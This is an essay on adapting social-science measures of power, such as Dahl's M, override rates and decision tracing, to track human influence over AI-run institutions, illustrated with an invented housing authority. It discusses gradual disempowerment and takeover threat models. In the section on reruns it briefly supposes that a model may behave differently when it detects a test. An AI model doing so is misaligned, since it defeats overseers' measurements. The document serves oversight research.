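# Concepts and Measures of Power from Social Science, and Their Use for Tracking Human Influence over AI-Run Systems

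## What does it mean to have power, and can an AI system be a party to it?

Power, or influence, is an actor's ability to make outcomes different from what they would otherwise be. Political scientists, sociologists and economists have proposed about a dozen ways to measure it, based on factors such as who wins votes, who sets the agenda, who depends on whom, or who is at the end of a chain of company shareholdings. They designed nearly all of these measures for relations between people, or between organisations that people run. AI systems now take part in some of the same decisions, which raises the questions of whether these measures still work when one party is software and whether they could show how much influence people keep over time.

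### The concern about gradual disempowerment

Most writing about AI risk deals with misuse or with a sudden takeover by systems that escape control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any AI system needing to plot against them.

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims. Economies, governments and other large systems do roughly what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without meaning to, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike, for instance, loses its force once the employer can run the plant without the strikers. Where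 a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively. Problems in one system also spread to others, as when a company spends its profits on lobbying. If people lose enough influence in these ways, they can no longer command resources or affect outcomes at all, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Elections are easy to see, but it is hard to know how much of institutions' good behaviour comes from their need for people, because nobody has observed a state or an economy without that need. Oil states come closest, since they need their citizens' taxes less.

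Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may be richer than ever but have less and less say. Growth, crime rates, tax revenue and other usual statistics could all look excellent during relative disempowerment, so they call for measures of human influence itself. They suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, the complexity of legislation (as a stand-in for whether people can understand it), and how well ordinary democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. They concede that for many of these systems nobody has an outside reference point to measure against. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people decide from AI that displaces them, which can't be determined by counting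 how many offices have adopted AI.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the whole scenario is technologically deterministic. Its feedback only makes things worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas historically people have organised, fought and changed course. This seems a good objection to the thesis as a forecast, but it is a weaker objection to the call for measurement. An indicator (something observable, recorded over time to stand for a quantity that cannot be observed directly) can go up as well as down, and if Jedlička is right about resistance, a decent indicator of human influence should register it.

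There is little work to report so far on measuring disempowerment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that would clearly define gradual disempowerment, which is still missing even for the military alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers a large-scale measurement from real conversations with AI assistants. Its findings include assistants writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users appear to follow word for word. But it studies individual users, and a town council's votes could stop mattering even if the town's residents all think for themselves.

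### What a statement about power has to contain

*The Concept of Power*, published by the political scientist Robert Dahl in 1957, became the standard starting point. It treats power as a relation in which one party has power over another to the extent that it gets the other to do something it would not otherwise have done. On this definition, a man who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even if they all do so, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends drivers off their usual route does have power over them, because they would not otherwise have left it.

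Naming the two parties is not enough, though. "The President has power over Congress" is true and nearly useless. Dahl asked for four more things:

- The **base** is everything an actor could draw on to affect others, whether or not it does so. A president has jobs to hand out, a veto, and some popularity with voters.
- The **means** are what the actor does with the base, such as promising a judgeship or threatening the veto.
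- The **scope** is the range of decisions or responses over which the actor has power. A president may be able to stop senators from overriding a veto and have no effect on how they run their committees.
- The **amount** is how far the actor's move changes the chance of the response.

Dahl was firm that the payoff lies in the responses. A large base only gives grounds for guessing that others will respond.

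Dahl was equally firm that there is no natural way to add power up. He could, with near certainty, make ten students come to a Friday afternoon examination. The New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. Dahl thought nobody could say who had more power until somebody decided, for some purpose, to treat the two cases as comparable. Anybody who wants a single number for "human influence" faces the same difficulty. One can ask how much influence people have over rents, or over whom a public body hires, but then has to argue about whether and how to combine the answers.

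Dahl's formulation is about power over someone. A broader notion is the power to bring something about, and theorists have long disagreed about which is basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* contrasts getting someone else to do what you want with an ability or capacity to act. According to Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, one tradition reduces all social power to power over others, while its rival treats the power to bring about outcomes as the core notion. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, focuses on "power over", arguing that questions about "power to" are mostly about fair distribution, for which political philosophy already has a vocabulary.

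The broader notion of power is the safer starting point for the concern about AI, because gains and losses of power need not balance. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that even if AI systems gained vast power, showing that people had lost theirs would take a further argument. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Tracking what AI systems can do is therefore a poor substitute for tracking what people can still bring about.

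Political scientists also describe three "faces" of power, ordered here from most to least visible. In the first, an actor prevails in an open disagreement. In the second, an actor keeps an issue or an option from reaching the people who decide. In the third, an actor shapes what others want, so that no disagreement arises.

### An invented housing authority

Definitions like these are easier to judge against a case. A hypothetical city housing authority has a board of seven commissioners, which decides by majority vote. Four commissioners are human, and copies of one AI model hold the other three seats. A second AI system ranks the 400 applications that arrive each week, recommends what to do with them, and drafts the authority's rules. Human caseworkers handle the applications and may overrule any recommendation. One supplier provides both the voting model and the second system.

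The invented authority combines several routes by which people might lose influence. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, describes three that he and the mathematician Alvin Moon identified. Organisations may automate people out of decisions. AI systems may effectively become members of the group that decides. AI systems may also have no vote but determine which options people see, which Boudreaux considers the subtlest route, since people don't miss options they never knew about. The invented authority has AI members on its board and an AI system that writes the first draft of every rule. Whether it has automated its caseworkers out of their decisions depends on how often they overrule the ranking and whether they have time to.

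In Dahl's terms, the parties look like this:

| Party | Base | Means | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four human commissioners | Four of seven votes | Voting | Whatever comes before the board |
| Three AI seats | Three of seven votes | Voting | Whatever comes before the board |
| Ranking and drafting system | First sight of every application, first draft of every rule | Rankings, recommendations, draft text | The order of applicants and the wording of rules |
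| Caseworkers | The right to overrule | Overruling a recommendation | Single applications |
| Supplier | Control of the models behind both systems | Changing or withdrawing them | Potentially everything the systems do |

The table has no column for the amount of power, which can't be read off an organisation chart. The amount may be nearly zero for a party with an impressive base, or large for one that looks like clerical support. Lazar's discussion of scale is relevant to the ranking system, since a small effect on each of many people can amount to a great deal of power over the group even when it gives very little over any one of them. If the system moves each application by only a few places, hardly any applicant could complain of much, but over a year of 400 applications a week it might still determine what kind of household gets a flat.

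### Actor or instrument?

Two rows of that table treat an AI system as a party to a power relation. Dahl's definition would not allow this, because it covers only relations among people. He noted that ordinary speech also applies "power" to animals and inanimate objects, but he left them out because people alone were enough to study. Even so, his list of possible actors includes offices, governments and nation-states, none of which has a mind of its own in the way a senator does.

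*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and proposes counting some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The claim concerns function and takes no position on consciousness or moral status. The paper's precedent is the company, which it says courts came to treat as an actor because people were already bargaining with it, regulating it and adjusting to it, without anyone first having to show that it had a mind. The paper's test for an actor has three parts: others must orient their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and must be unable to bypass or override it easily. By this test, a market is not an actor, because it has no bounded operations and produces no decisions attributable to it. A fraud-detection system is one if a bank freezes accounts based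 on its flags.

The problem with the three-part test is that a traffic light also seems to pass it. Drivers plan around the light, treat red as a decision, and cannot overrule it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also list other qualities of such actors, including opacity and difficulty of removal, and opacity at least would exclude the traffic light. But the example suggests that the test identifies a point that influence passes through. The test does not settle whose influence it is, and with a traffic light the obvious candidate is the engineer who set the timing.

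That thought underlies the other answer, that AI systems are instruments and power belongs to the people behind them. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes them as artefacts that people make for some purpose, and says their makers have the power to decide on their use. Lazar, in an abstract in MINT Lab's *Chapter on AI and Power in Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, likewise describes AI as something that some people use to exercise power over others. On this view, the invented board has four commissioners and no AI members in any meaningful sense. Its other three seats belong, in effect, to the supplier, or to whoever in the city chose the model and wrote its instructions.

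This answer has a weakness too, because it assumes that somebody is actually directing the model. Suppose the supplier's engineers don't know how their model will vote on a rule about rent arrears, and never check. One can still hold them responsible, but it is odd to say that they decided the matter.

Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* offers a position between the two answers, probably the best available. A system very likely has power itself if it can substantially affect people, could do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of some other agent. If those who design or deploy it control it effectively, the power is theirs. The answer therefore depends on facts about control, which can differ between two systems in the same building or change over the years for one system. As long as the authority's staff can change the ranking criteria, predict roughly what will happen, and check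 the results, the ranking system is their tool. (Lazar lists housing among the cases where power lies with the body that uses the decision-support system.) If the criteria come from training that nobody can explain, and the staff can no longer keep up with the weekly 400, the same software has moved some way towards being an actor.

The test is hard to apply. Lazar thinks dialogue systems such as ChatGPT are fairly clear cases of systems exercising power over their users. Yet the same chapter describes OpenAI as using its model to govern users by having it refuse certain requests, which makes the model sound like an instrument. Effective control comes in degrees, and a company may have a lot of control over what its model refuses but little over what it persuades people of.

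Much of the measuring can be done without settling whether an AI system can be a party to power. Dahl set three conditions for a power relation. One party's action must come before the other's response, the two parties must be connected, and the action must change the probability of the response. None of these conditions mentions a mind. To illustrate the first, Dahl describes a company whose president announces policies that everyone promptly obeys. An investigator then discovers that the head of sales had proposed every policy to the president beforehand. The investigator needs a record of who proposed what and when, and the same record would work if the proposals came from an AI drafting system. Dahl's measure doesn't depend on intent either. He imagines a father whose requests to stay home and mow the lawn reliably send his son off swimming. The father has a negative effect on the chance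 that his son will mow the lawn, even though he never wanted to.

The dispute also matters for working out who gained influence. Suppose the human commissioners' influence over allocation rules falls by half in five years. If the AI systems are instruments, that influence has gone to other people, perhaps a few managers at the supplier whom no tenant can vote out. If the systems are actors, it may no longer belong to any person. Kulveit and colleagues worry about both outcomes. Procurement and competition law might help with the supplier but would presumably do much less about a system that nobody controls. The fall would be the same size on either view, and detecting it doesn't require the systems to want anything. Only the commissioners need to have wants, which they can write down before they see the system's recommendation.

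## Who prevails when people and an AI system disagree?

The most direct test of power is to see whose wishes win when two parties want different things. Dahl's definition compares what people did with what they would otherwise have done, and his 1957 article turns the comparison into a number. Let p1 be the probability of some response when actor A does something to bring it about, and p2 the probability of the same response when A does nothing. A's power over that response is the difference:

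M = p1 − p2

The M in Dahl's measure stands for *Macht*, the German word for power. Dahl imagines that the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the president makes a televised appeal and a 0.1 chance if he doesn't, so M is the difference, 0.3. In his other example, a student named Jones has about a 0.01 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so M is zero. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 0.99, so M is 0.98.

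M can range from −1 to 1. At zero, the response is statistically independent of what A does, and there is no power relation. Dahl's two other conditions (A acts first, and something connects the parties) rule out many possible power relations before anyone estimates a probability. A value below zero means negative power, as when a father's request to mow the lawn makes his son go swimming instead. Dahl adds that people often said Stalin had this kind of power over American votes on foreign aid. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, points out that A can still use negative power by ordering the opposite of what A wants, if A knows that B will do the opposite out of spite. Caseworkers who distrust a ranking system could act like B and reject some recommendations simply because the system made them.

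Dahl's warning against adding power up applies to M too, because neither scope nor the number of people who respond has a natural scale. If one father can get his son to bathe and brush his teeth, and his neighbour can get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed, nobody can say which father has more power. Only the change in probability has an obvious order, and only when the scope and the people are the same. Baldwin's *Power and International Relations* contrasts power with purchasing power, which can be measured in money. Power has no common measure, and it can rise on one dimension while falling on another.

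### Senators, chameleons and satellites

In the second half of his article, Dahl applies the measure to the US Senate. He and two colleagues took the 34 senators who served continuously from early 1946 to late 1954 and ranked them by influence over the Senate's votes, once for foreign policy and once for tax and economic policy.

In theory, three probabilities matter for each senator: that a bill passes when the senator works for it (p1), works against it (p2), or does nothing (p3). The senator's power in working for bills is p1 − p3, and in working against them p3 − p2. When the two are added, p3 cancels out and leaves p1 − p2, which helped because roll calls record only votes for and against. The study ranked senators by comparing them in pairs. One senator outranked another if the Senate was more likely to pass a bill when the first supported it and the second opposed it than when their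 positions were reversed. Of 561 possible pairs, the study tabulated 158 for foreign policy and 206 for tax.

Senator George, who had long served on both relevant committees, ranked high on both lists. Byrd and Millikin ranked high on tax and low on foreign policy, which shows why a statement about power has to include its scope. Dahl found that the results roughly matched what people already believed about the Senate.

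Dahl then explained why these rankings should not be trusted too far. The study had no record of what senators did before a vote, so it used the vote itself as a stand-in. Suppose a senator takes no position on anything, guesses which side will win, and votes with it. If the guesses are always right, every bill the senator votes for passes and every bill the senator votes against fails. This "chameleon" gets the highest possible score, p1 − p2 = 1, without influencing anybody. A "satellite", who copies another senator, is a special case. If Senator Hoey had always copied Senator George (Dahl had no evidence that he did), he would have ranked as high as George without influencing anyone's vote.

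The invented housing board could easily have both kinds of chameleon. If its three AI seats sided with the majority on 95 motions out of 100, they might be influencing the other votes, or the model might be good at predicting how the four commissioners will vote. A commissioner who always waits to see how the AI seats lean would look just as successful. Dahl's remedy was to observe members' positions before the vote, though he doubted that anyone could collect much of this data, even for a body as well documented as the Senate.

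### Influence without an attempt

We can mistake chameleons for powerful people, and we can also miss power because nobody had to use it. In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich described the rule of anticipated reactions, in which people often comply because of how they expect somebody to react, before that person has done anything. A civil servant who knows that the minister would reject a proposal never makes the proposal, so the files contain no refusal.

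This is a problem for the 1957 measure, which starts from an act by A that comes before B's response. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected that Dahl's conditions exclude influence that works through anticipated reactions or manipulated information. In a 1975 book, Nagel, a student of Dahl's, proposed treating A's preferences as the cause, whether or not A acts on them, so that A has power over an outcome if A's preferences about it affect it. Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl adopted this change the following year, and that it was the only fundamental revision he ever made to his definition. Abizadeh gives another reason to welcome the change, which is that in a patriarchal society a man can often satisfy his aims where a woman cannot, sometimes without any intentional action.

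Anticipation also makes power harder to see as it grows. Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, note that people can form expectations of a powerful party from hearsay, tradition or experience of similar people, even if they have no experience of that party. They suggest that as a power relation settles, the same resources bring more compliance, while open demands, promises and threats become rarer. They present this as an untested intuition for a theory to explain. If it is right, a count of open conflicts will tend to fall as one party becomes dominant.

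A low number of overrides in the invented authority's logs does not show whether caseworkers have influence over outcomes. They may have lost it because a manager once questioned caseworkers who overruled the system, word got round, and now hardly anyone does it. Or the supplier may have trained the system on the caseworkers' own past decisions until it recommended what they would have chosen anyway, in which case their preferences govern the outcome without anybody having to object.

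Nagel's version suggests a way to tell the histories apart. Have the authority assign applications to caseworkers at random, and pick two who differ: working alone, one would refuse 30% of applicants and the other 10%. If they refuse 13% and 12% when working with the system, it hardly matters who handles a file, and their preferences count for little. If the gap stays at 20 points, their preferences still count, even if the system has learned to suit each of them so well that neither ever overrules it. (A system fitted to the caseworkers' average view would defeat this test, and one would have to compare offices instead.)

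Nagel's change also shifts the focus from how other people respond to what outcome results, which can greatly change how much power a measure assigns. Riker compared five formal definitions of power, including Dahl's, and found at least four different meanings. He imagined three people with equal chances to influence an outcome and no chance to influence each other. A voting index by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik gives each of them a third of the power, while Dahl's measure gives each of them zero because none can make another do anything.

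He traced the split to two notions of cause: a recipe for producing an effect by manipulating something, and a full statement of the conditions that are necessary and sufficient for the effect. He preferred definitions of the second sort, after admitting that he first wanted to banish the word "power" altogether. His preference poses a problem for anyone worried about AI, because shares in the Shapley–Shubik index always sum to one, so whatever one voter loses, the others gain. An index like that could never show a general loss of control in which nobody gains.

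The Senate study suggests a workable compromise, which is to treat the Senate as a whole as the party that responds. Similarly, the three AI seats on the housing board may have an M of zero over each commissioner but a large M over the board's decisions.

### Rerunning a system

Dahl could not observe how a senator would have voted on the same bill without having heard from the White House, so he had to pool different bills from eight years and assume that they were comparable. With an AI system, staff can often present the same case twice and change only one thing.

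Staff at the invented authority could submit a single application 100 times with a caseworker's note that the family is sleeping in a car, and 100 times without the note. If the application reaches the top 50 in 70 of the runs with the note and 20 of the runs without it, the note has an M of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 over that response. This is almost exactly the quantity Dahl defined, measured for one case with nothing else changed. Whoever decides what goes into the notes has that much power over the ranking of this application. Staff can run the same test on a manager's instruction or a change in the written criteria.

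Rerunning votes also helps identify chameleons, members who take whatever position they expect to win. Staff can give the AI seats the same board papers with every sign of the commissioners' leanings removed. If the model's vote changes on 40 of 100 motions, it was responding to the commissioners on those 40, even if it had often been on the winning side.

Reruns have several limits. They measure how the system responds to people but not how people respond to the system, which matters more for the caseworkers. They also hold fixed everything that happened before the input arrived, including training. In the second history above, where the system learned the caseworkers' standards, removing today's note would reveal none of that influence. Measuring it would require training the system again on different decisions. Reruns also depend on the supplier keeping old versions available. Finally,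 a model that can distinguish a test from a live case may respond to them differently, so staff should make reruns look like ordinary work.

### Officials with and without a recommendation

For the human half, the next best method is to randomise. In each case, we can observe the decision an official makes with the recommendation or without it, but not both. If researchers randomly choose which officials see the recommendation in which cases, the difference between decisions made with and without it estimates its average effect.

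Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed early data from what they describe as the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that American courts use when deciding whom to release before trial. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, returned to the trial with slightly updated data. The setting is Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either demands cash bail or releases the arrested person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. The tool scores the person's risk from age and eight or so facts about criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers computed a recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge only in a random selection. Their counts give the following picture (the percentages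 are simple division):

| | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge departed from the recommendation | 284 (30.1%) | 232 (24.5%) |
| Judge set cash bail where the tool recommended it | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| Judge gave a signature bond where the tool recommended it | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) |

Showing judges the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). In Dahl's terms, the recommendation had an M of about 0.06 over the judge's decision. The effect seems to have been somewhat larger when the tool recommended cash bail (about 0.08) than when it recommended release (about 0.03), but the groups are too small to support a firm conclusion about the difference.

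The tool's influence did not improve the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's rate of misclassification (demanding bail from people who would have behaved well, or releasing people who wouldn't) stayed the same when the recommendation was available. The tool on its own would have done worse than the judge, mostly by recommending cash bail too often. Accuracy is hard to measure here because nobody observes what a person held to cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Influence is much easier to measure because it requires only the decisions, not knowledge of who was right.

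An average effect can also be small because larger effects in opposite directions partly cancel. Imai and Jiang found suggestive evidence that the tool led to more lenient decisions for women at all levels of risk, and to harsher ones for men whom it rated as risky.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research on such tools, mostly American and mostly from 2010 to 2025, and also concluded that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, with judges often overriding them. The search was not exhaustive, and most tools in use are simple statistical formulas, which are old technology. One systematic review of six pretrial tools found accuracy scores between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges also have information that the tools lack, such as whether a person shows remorse. These findings are therefore not good evidence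 that people would be as ready to override a system that reads the whole file and writes a fluent argument for its recommendation.

The trials probably understate the tool's influence for another reason. A judge who sees its recommendation in some cases may learn what it tends to penalise and apply that when deciding the others without it. The tool then slightly influences the "unaided" decisions too, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

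### Why an override rate says little by itself

An office can easily track how often people overrule its AI system, but this rate doesn't measure power without a second number. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux lists the rate among the trends he would watch, along with how much time people have to decide and how wide the system's authority is.

At the invented authority, caseworkers overruled the system in 40 of the last 1,000 cases, an override rate of 4%. That rate could mean that the system controls the decisions, or that it is so good that people rarely need to correct it. We would need to know how often the caseworkers disagreed with the system, whether or not they overruled it, to tell which.

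So the authority runs a blind test. Caseworkers decide the same 1,000 cases from the files alone, without seeing any recommendation, and they come out differently from the system in 200. These are the contested cases: decisions on which people, judging alone, would have chosen differently from the AI system. Assume that the 40 overruled cases were all among them. Then the caseworkers prevailed in 40 out of 200, or 20% of contested cases, and the system prevailed in 160. With other results from the blind test, the same 4% would have meant something else entirely:

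| Cases overruled, of 1,000 | Contested cases in the blind test | Share in which caseworkers prevail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 40 | 100% |
| 40 | 80 | 50% |
| 40 | 200 | 20% |
| 40 | 400 | 10% |

The trend in the override rate can mislead as badly as its level. Suppose the supplier improves the system, and a year later the caseworkers overrule it in only 20 cases out of 1,000, half as many as before. If the blind test now finds only 20 contested cases, the caseworkers prevail in 100% of them, up from 20%.

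The same figures also give Dahl's measure, M. Caseworkers' decisions match the system's in 800 cases out of 1,000 without a recommendation and in 960 with one, so M is 0.96 − 0.80 = 0.16, nearly three times the effect in Dane County. The Dane County figures can in turn be used to estimate how often the judge prevailed. The judge departed from the tool in 30.1% of cases when unaided and 24.5% when shown the recommendation, so the judge prevailed in at most about 81% of contested cases (24.5/30.1), with a sampling error of about 12 points. The true share would be lower if there was negative power, meaning that the recommendation sometimes drove the judge away from a decision the two would otherwise have shared, because the 24.5% would then include cases that were never contested. The same correction would lower the housing authority's 20%.

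The simplest way to run the blind test is to have caseworkers record their own decision just before they see the system's recommendation, which resembles Boudreaux's habit of setting out his ideas before he consults a model. But people who have just written down an answer may defend it, which would change the override rate that the test is meant to help interpret. Using different caseworkers for the blind decisions avoids this, but two people reading the same file don't always agree. The authority should therefore have some files decided blind twice, to see how much of the disagreement with the system is ordinary human inconsistency.

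A harder objection is that a caseworker who gives way to the system hasn't always lost. In some of the 160 cases, the recommendation may have drawn attention to a document the caseworker had missed, and the caseworker was glad to be corrected. In others, the caseworker may have accepted it because it was late in the day and many files were left. Both are counted as cases in which the system prevailed. That fits the definition of power used here, since the outcome changed either way, but anyone deciding whether to worry will want to separate them. One method is to plant bad recommendations among closed files, where they can't harm applicants. Caseworkers who accept sound advice and reject the planted errors are using their judgement, but if they accept both at the same rate, their right to overrule the system has become a formality.

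## Should one count posts, ask insiders, or trace decisions?

An override log covers one office and one kind of decision. To find out who has influence over a whole city or company, researchers need a method that works with hundreds of decisions and incomplete records. American social scientists argued over how to do this from the 1950s to the 1980s, in the community power debate. They used three main methods: asking well-informed people who has influence (the reputational method), counting the important posts people hold (the positional method), and tracing who got their way on particular issues (the decisional method).

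### Atlanta, the national elite and New Haven

For *Community Power Structure* (1953), the sociologist Floyd Hunter asked insiders who held power in Atlanta. He collected the names of more than 175 prominent people and had 14 local judges pick out the most influential, which gave him a list of 40. He interviewed most of the 40 and asked, among other things, which ten people on the list they would choose to decide on a major project. Most of the 40 came from business, and only four held government posts. Hunter concluded that a small group of businessmen who knew one another well settled the city's policy informally, and that officials carried it out.

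In *Basics of Studying Power*, Domhoff describes the usual form of the method. Researchers ask reporters, administrators and other likely observers to name powerful people, then interview those people and ask them for more names. They stop when no new names come up, usually after three or four rounds. The result can depend on which observers they start with, how they word the question, and who has been in the newspapers lately.

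C. Wright Mills, another sociologist, counted posts. In *The Power Elite* (1956), he looked at who held the top positions in the largest American corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch of government. These people had similar backgrounds and moved between the three hierarchies, and Mills concluded that they formed a single elite that made the most important national decisions. Positions are easy to look up and to compare over decades. Domhoff mentions a study that used seats in Parliament to chart how business leaders replaced landed aristocrats in Britain. But he also warns that people in leadership positions sometimes have little more than formal authority. Dahl criticized Mills on similar grounds. He argued in 1958 that to show that an elite rules, one has to find a set of decisions on which the elite wanted something different from everybody else and check whether the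 elite usually won.

Dahl's own study, *Who Governs?* (1961), traced decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, public education and the parties' nominations for office. Dahl's team used interviews, documents and direct observation to reconstruct who had proposed each policy the city adopted, who had blocked others' proposals, and whose proposals had failed. The team counted each adopted proposal or successful veto as a success, and ranked the people with the largest share of successes in an issue area as its most influential. Baldwin sums up the result as the "pluralist" conclusion that the most influential people differed from one area to the next. The mayor was one of very few people who mattered in more than one area.

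Tracing decisions comes closest to Dahl's definition of power, but Domhoff considers it the hardest method to use accurately. Parts of a decision may stay hidden, and participants exaggerate or play down what they did, or forget it once they have moved on.

### Did the method determine the result?

Both findings could be right, since Atlanta and New Haven are different cities, but the difference could also come from the methods. In 1966 the sociologist John Walton reviewed 33 studies of 55 communities and found that researchers who asked about reputations tended to find a small group at the top, while those who traced decisions tended to find shifting coalitions or rival factions. The choice of method also varied by discipline, with sociologists mostly asking about reputations and political scientists mostly tracing decisions.

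Walton's pattern doesn't prove that the methods caused the results, because researchers may have chosen methods that suited the towns they studied. Studying the same city again with a different approach is a better test. M. Kent Jennings did this in Atlanta, combining several methods, and his *Community Influentials* (1964) reported coalitions and no single ruling group. But Atlanta might have changed since Hunter's interviews.

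Domhoff's re-study of New Haven, *Who Really Rules?* (1978), largely avoids that problem because it covers the same events and draws partly on Dahl's own interviews. Dahl had credited the mayor and his staff with starting the city's large redevelopment programme. Domhoff traced the plans further back, to the Chamber of Commerce and Yale University, and concluded that business had set the direction before the mayor took it up. Both men traced decisions, but they disagreed about where this one began. I think the most useful lesson of the debate for studying AI systems is that the first recorded proposal may be a late step in a longer process.

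Nelson Polsby, who had worked with Dahl in New Haven, defended the decisional method in *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963). He objected that asking "who runs this town?" presupposes that somebody does, so almost any answer will produce an elite. He thought a researcher should first ask whether anyone runs the town at all. Dahl's design left that question open, since it could have found the same few winners in all three areas. Baldwin notes that the political theorist Steven Lukes, one of Dahl's best-known critics, also defended the pluralists in 1974 against the charge that their methods had predetermined their conclusions. A separate problem is that the method misses issues that never come up for decision.

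Baldwin argues that the critics were attacking operational measures, the rules a researcher uses to decide who counts as influential, and that the debate had little to do with the concept of power. *Who Governs?* used six of these measures, and its most cited critics, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, discussed only one, the ability to initiate or veto proposals. If Baldwin is right, people can agree on what power is and still reach opposite conclusions about the same city. A shared definition of human influence over AI systems would therefore not settle how much influence people have.

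### Counting where AI systems are in use

Most public statistics on the spread of AI resemble Mills's method in that they show where the systems are and leave readers to infer influence from presence. In a report for its Economic Index, the AI company Anthropic compares each country's use of its model Claude with what the country's working-age population would predict. Singapore uses Claude 4.6 times as much as predicted, and Nigeria 0.2 times. These ratios don't measure how much influence people in either country have lost over their lives, and Singaporeans may have gained some.

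The main objection to using adoption counts as indicators of disempowerment is that they treat different kinds of use alike. A caseworker who uses an AI system to find an overlooked rule that gets a family housed counts the same as one who signs whatever the system recommends.

One could also record how people use the system. *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (Axios, 2025) reports that in the company's first such breakdown, 57% of use was "augmentation", where the AI works with a person, and 43% was "automation", where it performs the task directly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the distinction subtle. It also doesn't show whether people gain or lose influence. Someone who hands over the formatting of letters loses nothing that matters, although this is automation. Spending an hour discussing a difficult application with an AI system would count as augmentation, but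 the person may be talked out of a sound judgement.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses millions of interactions to study how much autonomy people grant to AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks). This measures delegation, which is closer to what we want to know. But people also delegate to get more of what they want, so a dashboard would still need to measure whether they got it.

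Suppose the caseworkers at the hypothetical housing authority list the 40 families they consider most urgent each month. Without the AI system, they manage to house 18 of the 40. If they house 30 with it, their influence has grown, even if they use the system for every application. If they house only 10, their influence has shrunk, although they use the system just as much. It would also be useful to record the share of contested cases in which people prevail.

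Any figure for the fraction of work that AI systems do is also hard to interpret because, as a reader commented on Redwood Research's blog, having these systems changes what work a company does. If an office starts using them to produce thousands of reports that nobody would have written by hand, the AI share of its work rises even though people still do all their old tasks.

### Asking who "leads"

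Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. For the first, Anthropic built a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

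By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic sampled work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 tasks. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

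This is close to Hunter's method, with a model in place of the 14 judges, though the model works from records while Hunter's judges relied on what they knew of the city. Both methods produce an informed observer's opinion about who leads, and here the observer is a version of the party under study. Outsiders can't tell from the 26% whether that makes the rating too high or too low. Anthropic could find out by having its researchers, and a model from another company, rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

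Asking staff instead would raise problems of calibration and selection. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews an earlier Anthropic risk report, that it is hard to get calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. TechRadar's *Anthropic says leaders pushing AI can make workers feel watched* describes a study based on 66 interviews at 58 organisations that use Claude. The study left out organisations that had tried Claude and given it up, whose staff might well have had a different view of who was in charge.

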